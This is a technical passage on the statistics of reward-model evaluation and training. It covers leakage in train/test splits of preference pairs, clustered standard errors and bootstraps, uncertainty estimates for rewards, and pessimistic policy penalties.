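*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers some evidence that different models make more varied mistakes than repeated samples from one model. The researchers had a model write several solutions to each maths problem, kept those whose answer matched a target, and trained the model on them. When the target was the consensus of other models, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose by 4.5 percentage points. This was most of the gain from using the correct answers as targets, and clearly more than the gain from using the model's own most common answer. Accuracy fell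 by 1.3 points on a set of easier problems and by 0.7 on science questions. Each figure comes from one training run, so only the order of the methods on MATH-500 is informative.

The benefit may not carry over to preferences. Consensus is a strong sign of correctness on a maths problem because there are many possible wrong answers, and models that make unrelated mistakes rarely agree on the same one. When two judges are both wrong about a comparison, they always agree, because it has only two possible answers. Language models may also share a bias toward confident, well-formatted text because they trained on similar data, and a panel of them would then agree because of style rather than quality.

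Developers can measure c for their own panel by recording each judge's errors on a set of comparisons with reliable human labels, then correlating those errors across pairs of judges. Several people should label each comparison, because a mistake in a single human label counts as an error for every judge that disagrees with it, which inflates c. Developers should also calculate c separately for comparisons where the longer response is worse, or where one response comes from a judge's own model family. Judges are most likely to fail together on these comparisons, and averaging them with easier comparisons would hide this.

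## Error bars and held-out tests that respect shared data

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. If the same prompts, responses or raters appear on both sides of the split, the measured accuracy can be too high. Even when none appear on both sides, test comparisons that share any of these with one another can be correlated, which makes the measured accuracy less precise than it would be with the same number of independent comparisons.

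### How a random split rewards memorization

If a developer splits rankings of nine responses into pairs and puts a random 10% of the pairs in the test set, each response in a test pair also appears in seven other pairs, most of which are in the training data. Chemists who predict differences between molecules face the same problem. In an example from *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction*, three molecules form three pairs. If two of the pairs go into training, both molecules in the third pair are already in the training data.

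When pairs come from rankings, the training pairs can also reveal the test labels. If A beats B and B beats C in the training data, A must beat C in the test data. With nine responses per prompt and a 10% test set, about 73% of the test pairs follow from two training pairs in this way. If the nine responses were equally good, no model could beat 50% on a new prompt. But a network that had memorized the training pairs would get that 73% right and half of the rest by guessing, for a test accuracy of about 87%.

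A test set like this also hides the overfitting that early stopping is meant to prevent. When the reward model memorizes a rater's passing impression of a response, the loss falls on both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the developer sees no reason to stop training.

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrects an error of this kind in an earlier version of the paper. The paper tests, on comparisons from the helpful-harmless data, whether a small classifier can use a language model's internal activity to predict which of two replies a person preferred. In the earlier version, each comparison produced two rows, one with the difference between the replies and one with that difference reversed. A random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy was 84.5%. When Kirin kept both rows in the same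 set, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

Leakage can also make accuracy look too low. A second classifier in the first version scored each reply separately and was right 21.75% of the time, far below chance. For 74% of test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label. The classifier had learned to recognize the conversation, so it tended to give the test reply the other reply's label. When the data was split so that both replies in a pair stayed together, it was right 54.9% of the time.

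The 23-point drop is extreme because the test set contained mirror images of training rows. A random split of distinct pairs would usually inflate accuracy less. Kirin's corrected figure may still be slightly high, because splitting by pair can put different turns of one conversation in both the training and test sets. Kirin recommends checking that no group appears in both sets, which works for any kind of group.

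Researchers who work with pairs often don't report checking for leakage between training and test data. *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*, a review of 60 studies, found that random splits of drug pairs were the most common test and that only three mentioned leakage. Some of the others may have avoided it without saying so.

### Splits by prompt, user and rater

The right split depends on what will be new when the reward model is in use.

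| Unit kept on one side of the split | What the test accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Pair | New labels on prompts, responses and raters that may be familiar |
| Prompt | New prompts, but possibly from the same users and judged by the same raters |
| User who wrote the prompt | New users' prompts, judged by the same raters |
| Rater | New raters' judgements, possibly of familiar prompts and responses |
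| Prompt and rater | New raters' judgements of new prompts |

Ranking data needs to be split at least by prompt. That may not be enough when one user sends the same instructions many times with small changes, because near-copies of a prompt can end up in both the training and test sets. The InstructGPT team split its data by user ID, so its validation and test sets had no prompts from users in the training data. It also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and kept at most 200 prompts per user. For conversations, the equivalent is to keep all turns of a conversation in the same set.

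The split by user did not separate raters. When the team tested on held-out labelers, accuracy dropped by 2.8 points. That drop is a more realistic guide than Kirin's result to how much a grouped split changes a full reward model's accuracy.

When several people judge the same pair, splitting the data by rater alone can also leak information between the training and test sets. The reward model may memorize what the other raters thought of those two responses, including merits and faults that it could not detect in new text. Its accuracy on the held-out rater then reflects how well raters agree about responses the model saw in training.

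Holding out both prompts and raters keeps the test set from sharing either with the training set, but it reduces the data available for each set. If a developer holds out a random 20% of prompts and 20% of raters, only 4% of the comparisons have both a new prompt and a new rater. Another 64% are available for training, and the remaining 32% belong in neither set. The developer can still use that 32% for separate tests on new prompts with familiar raters and on familiar prompts with new raters.

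Biologists who predict whether two proteins interact divide their test pairs in a similar way. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* sorts them by whether the training data contain both proteins, one or neither. A developer could hold out some of the responses to each prompt and sort test pairs of responses the same way. If accuracy is much higher on pairs with responses that appeared in training, the model has probably memorized those responses.

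### The standard error of an accuracy

After a split by prompt, the usual standard error for accuracy is still too small if the test set has several pairs per prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for test questions that come in groups. For pairs grouped by prompt, the calculation is

standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over prompts of [Σ over the prompt's pairs of (score − accuracy)]²),

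where n is the number of pairs and the score is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This is the robust variance applied to an average.

If accuracy is 70% and the model gets all six pairs from one prompt right, each pair is 0.3 above the average. The clustered formula adds these deviations and then squares the total, which gives 1.8² = 3.24. The naive formula squares each deviation before adding, which gives 6 × 0.09 = 0.54. For a prompt with four right and two wrong, the deviations add up to −0.2, so the clustered formula gives 0.04 and the naive one gives 1.34. The clustered standard error is therefore larger than the naive one when correct predictions are concentrated on some prompts and mistakes on others.

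To plan a test set before any labels exist, the developer can use the design effect from the previous section. With 1,000 prompts and six pairs each, the naive standard error at 70% accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 6,000) = 0.59 percentage points.

If the correlation between two scores on the same prompt is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The correct standard error is then 0.59 × √2 = 0.84 points, and the 6,000 pairs give the same precision as 3,000 independent ones.

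The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but part of it can be calculated. If one rater ranks K equally good responses, the design effect for the accuracy of any model that scores them is (2K + 5)/9. For four responses, this is 1.44, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.09 among the six pairs. This design effect is smaller than the earlier factor of (K + 1)/3 because some pairs' scores are negatively correlated. The rest of the 0.2 has to come from other sources, mainly prompts on which the model does unusually well or badly.

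Miller gives three real cases, using Anthropic models on tests of reading and mathematics:

| Test | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. With these clusters of ten, a standard-error ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28. These results suggest that 0.2 is a reasonable guess for this correlation and that the correction can range from slight to very large, though they don't come from tests of reward models.

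Miller recommends comparing two reward models on the same test set by taking the difference between their scores on each question and applying the clustered formula to those differences. Suppose one model scores 71.2% and the other 70%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the 6,000 pairs. The naive standard error of the difference is 0.50 points, so the 1.2-point gap is 2.4 standard errors and looks significant. If the differences have a correlation of 0.2 within prompts, the standard error is 0.71 points and the gap is only 1.7 standard errors.

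Clustering by rater works the same way, but the number of clusters is often too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, because with fewer the formula gives standard errors that are too small. A team of 40 contractors is below that minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. For small test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals from a Bayesian model did better than those from clustered standard errors. The model gives each group of questions its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy.

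### Resampling whole prompts and raters

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by imitating the collection of new test sets. With prompts as clusters, it has three steps:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and about 37% not at all.
2. Take all the pairs from each prompt drawn, and recompute the accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

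If the developer resamples individual pairs instead, the bootstrap reproduces the naive 0.59 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Kirin's companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), resamples questions rather than answers. When it compares two methods, it uses the same resampled questions for both.

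Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no convenient formula, such as calibration error or the quality of the response that a reward model picks from a group.

Resampling prompts does not account for shared raters. If each prompt has just one rater, the developer can resample raters and take all their prompts along, because the rater's cluster already contains the prompt's. Suppose each of 40 raters ranked 25 of the 1,000 prompts, and scores on different prompts by the same rater have a correlation of 0.02. This would happen if the model's accuracy varied from rater to rater with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Each pair then shares a prompt with five others and only a rater with another 144, so the design effect is

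1 + 5 × 0.2 + 144 × 0.02 = 4.9,

and the standard error is 1.3 points.

When several raters judge each prompt, the prompt clusters and rater clusters overlap without either kind containing the other. A two-way bootstrap draws prompts and raters separately. If a draw includes a prompt twice and a rater three times, that rater's comparisons on that prompt count 2 × 3 = 6 times. This method captures the correlation from shared prompts and shared raters, but it counts the variance from noise specific to each comparison about three times. If different raters had judged the six pairs from each prompt in the example, the two-way bootstrap would give about 1.6 points instead of 1.3.

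The developer can avoid the excess by adding the variance with prompts as clusters to the variance with raters as clusters, then subtracting the variance with each combination of prompt and rater as a cluster. The subtraction corrects for the terms that the first two variances both include. With only a few raters the result can be erratic, and the two-way bootstrap is then safer because it tends to make the error bars too wide, not too narrow.

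As with the reward model itself, the calculation needs to account for raters only if the developer wants to know the accuracy for people outside the test set.

### Error bars on the rewards

Many uses of a reward model require an estimate of how uncertain each reward is, which a single accuracy number doesn't provide. The common methods for estimating this uncertainty differ in where they treat comparisons as independent.

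To estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models and takes the standard deviation of their rewards. If the models all train on the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds, this measures the randomness of training, not how the rewards would change with new prompts or raters. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten models on one dataset with identical settings and found that they gave widely different rewards to the same short answer about who created Superman. The rewards could vary this much even if the data were plentiful, and the models could also agree closely if one person had supplied every label.

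Some ensembles train each reward model on its own random draw, with replacement, from the comparisons. Drawing individual pairs treats them as independent. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and a model's draw would almost never miss all of them, so nearly every member of the ensemble would learn from that rater's impression of the responses. If the developer draws whole prompts, about 37% of the members train without the ranking, and the spread in rewards across members reflects how much the rewards depend on it. Drawing whole raters makes the spread also reflect how much the rewards depend on each rater's lasting tastes.

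The spread in rewards across models can also be too large because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two responses' rewards. Two models can give the same gap for every pair and still differ by a constant in their rewards. *RewardUQ* limits this by adding a penalty that pulls rewards toward zero. It is simpler to measure the spread of the gap instead of the spread of each reward.

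Dropout, one of the methods in *RewardUQ*, trains a single model, then switches off random parts of its last layer 20 times to measure how much the reward changes. Like changing the seed, this varies the network but not the data. The developer can account for shared data only by training on resampled prompts or raters, or by rescaling the spread on a grouped test set.

**A Bayesian last layer.** Here the network's features stay fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If x is the difference between the two responses' features in a comparison, and p is the predicted probability that the first one wins, the certainty about the weights is the matrix

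H = Σ p(1 − p) xxᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over all pairs and λ sets the strength of the prior. The uncertainty of a reward with features z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Each pair adds its own term to the sum, so a ranking of nine adds 36 terms as if 36 people had voted.

For rankings, scaling down the likelihood is an easy correction. The developer multiplies each pair's term in both the loss and H by the earlier weight of 3/(K + 1), which is 0.3 for a ranking of nine. With a weight of 0.3, the error bars become 1.83 times as wide where the data outweigh the prior.

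No single factor can correct for shared raters because the design effect varies by feature. In the earlier example with 40 contractors, it was about 63 for length but 1 for any feature that raters value equally. The robust variance is a matrix, so it can correct each feature by a different amount, but it needs many more clusters than features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whereas 40 raters can provide information about at most 40 directions. A developer would have to limit the correction for raters to a few features, such as length and tone.

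**Confidence sets.** Zhu and colleagues define a set of weights that should contain the true ones with a chosen probability. It consists of every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f²,

where θ̂ is the fitted value and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the pairs. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well. Its radius f depends on the number of observations n and the number of features d, and apart from the terms in λ it is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where δ is the allowed chance of missing the truth.

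For rankings split into pairs, Zhu and colleagues average Σ over the pairs but set n to the number of rankings, so their guarantee does not rely on independence within a ranking. The guarantee is cautious, because it counts a ranking of nine equally good responses as one observation, although such a ranking carries about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. A developer who uses the formula for single comparisons and enters the number of pairs as n makes the radius for these rankings six times smaller than theirs, and 1.83 times smaller than the data justify. Their proof still requires the rankings to be independent, an assumption that fails when a few contractors produce them all.

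### What recent comparisons tested

*RewardUQ*, the broadest comparison of these methods, covers an ensemble of 20 small output layers, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It uses three preference datasets for training, starting models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the RewardBench benchmark for testing.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output layers when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the network's features fixed did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

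*RewardUQ* reports no grouping by prompt or rater in training or in scoring. Grouping by prompt would have changed little on UltraFeedback, because the version used has about 62,000 training pairs, close to one per prompt. But GPT-4 supplied all the scores behind those pairs, and none of the four methods includes the uncertainty from having a single judge.

The scores would also have trouble detecting error bars that are too narrow. If a model had no error bars, so that its upper and lower probability limits both equaled its prediction, its measured error for those limits would be half its ordinary calibration error. Calibration errors in the study were typically below 0.10, so such a model would typically score below 0.05, compared with reported figures that were typically below 0.04.

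The main ranking score is also a weak test of whether an interval has the right width. It gives credit for correct predictions where the intervals of the two rewards don't overlap, and it penalizes wrong ones. A model with 80% accuracy and no error bars would score about 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is useful for finding models that are confident when they are correct.

A more direct test is to split the prompts in half, train a reward model on each half and compare the reward gaps the two models give the same new pairs. If the error bars from each half are correct, the two gaps should typically differ by about √2 times one error bar. Splitting the raters instead of the prompts tests whether the error bars account for differences in taste.

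The theory for such data is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons may be adaptive, prompts uneven and raters varied, and write that valid inference under these conditions "remains largely open".

### Penalties that are too small

Developers use error bars to stop a language model from chasing rewards that are high only by mistake. A common method subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward:

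penalized reward = reward − c × uncertainty.

If every error bar is too small by the same factor, the developer can compensate by raising c, the multiple of the error bar subtracted from each reward. But dependence usually affects some features more than others. Suppose response A has a reward of 1.0, mostly because it is long, and response B has a reward of 0.8, mostly because it is accurate. Error bars that ignore dependence are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so A ranks higher whatever c is, because it has both the higher reward and the smaller error bar. If a few raters supplied the labels, the correct error bar for A might be 0.8, while B's stays at 0.2. With c = 1, the penalized rewards are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so B ranks higher.

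Banerjee and colleagues apply the penalty during reinforcement learning, penalizing the policy more for moving toward responses with uncertain rewards. In a small example with three possible responses, the trained policy had a 39% chance of being worse than the starting policy when training ignored the uncertainty, and a 0.15% chance when training used it. For each combination of language model and reward model, they also trained 80 policies with the penalty and 80 without it. The true rewards of the policies trained with the penalty varied less.

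Their theory assumes that the errors in different rewards are independent, but shared raters break this assumption. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses whose rewards have independent errors of size 1, the error in its average reward is only 0.1. If the responses are all long and the error comes from the weight on length, it doesn't average out and stays close to 1. Even if the error bars for single responses are correct, treating the errors as independent would therefore make a general shift toward longer answers look much safer than it is.

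Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy handles shared errors better, because it works with the uncertainty of the weights. For each policy, it finds the lowest average reward that any θ in the confidence set would give, and it then chooses the policy for which this worst case is best. The worst case equals

estimated average reward − f × √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x),

where x is now the policy's average features minus those of a reference response. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

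The guarantee for this policy requires the confidence set to contain the true weights. Every policy's true value is then at least its worst case over the set. Because the chosen policy has the highest worst case, its true value is at least the worst case of the best policy. So it falls short of the best policy by at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its worst case, which shrinks as 1/√n when the data cover that policy well.

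If the set is too small, the first step fails, and the chosen policy's worst-case value may be far above its true value. How often the first step fails depends on the number of features. With naive error bars on rankings of nine equally good responses, a 95% interval for a single weight contains the true value about 72% of the time, while a 95% set for ten weights contains the true weights only about 14% of the time.

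As the set shrinks to a point, the penalty disappears and the method reduces to the ordinary one, which trusts the fitted rewards. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses and prove that the ordinary policy's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 however much data there is, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall goes to zero as the data grow. Error bars that are too small shrink the set, which moves a developer from the pessimistic policy toward the ordinary one.

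Developers rarely compute such a set for large neural networks. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model as a rough substitute. That penalty doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so splitting rankings into pairs doesn't weaken it. It also applies equally to changes that the data support well and changes that rest on a few people's tastes.

### Choosing the next comparison

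Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which comparison to collect next. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose difference in features, x, has the largest √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x), because past comparisons cover that difference worst. If every error bar is too small by the same factor, the order of the candidates hardly changes. But developers who stop collecting when the uncertainty falls below a threshold will stop too soon, and those who add a bonus to uncertain responses will explore too little.

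Unequal amounts of sharing also change the order in which the rule covers features. When one rater ranks nine responses, the ranking yields 36 comparisons, and the rule counts them as if 36 different people had each made one. The features that distinguish those responses then look well covered, so the rule moves on to other features before a second rater has given an opinion.

The problem is worse when the developer also chooses the rater. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each rater a reliability parameter and pick the comparison and rater that together are expected to provide the most information. If the model has no term for personal taste, these methods will often keep picking the most consistent rater. In the earlier example, where raters' weights on length had a standard deviation of 0.5, the first label from a new rater provides about 50 times as much information about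 the average weight as the 101st label from the same person. A developer who wants to learn what people generally prefer should therefore include rater effects in the model that selects comparisons, or at least limit how many questions go to each person.
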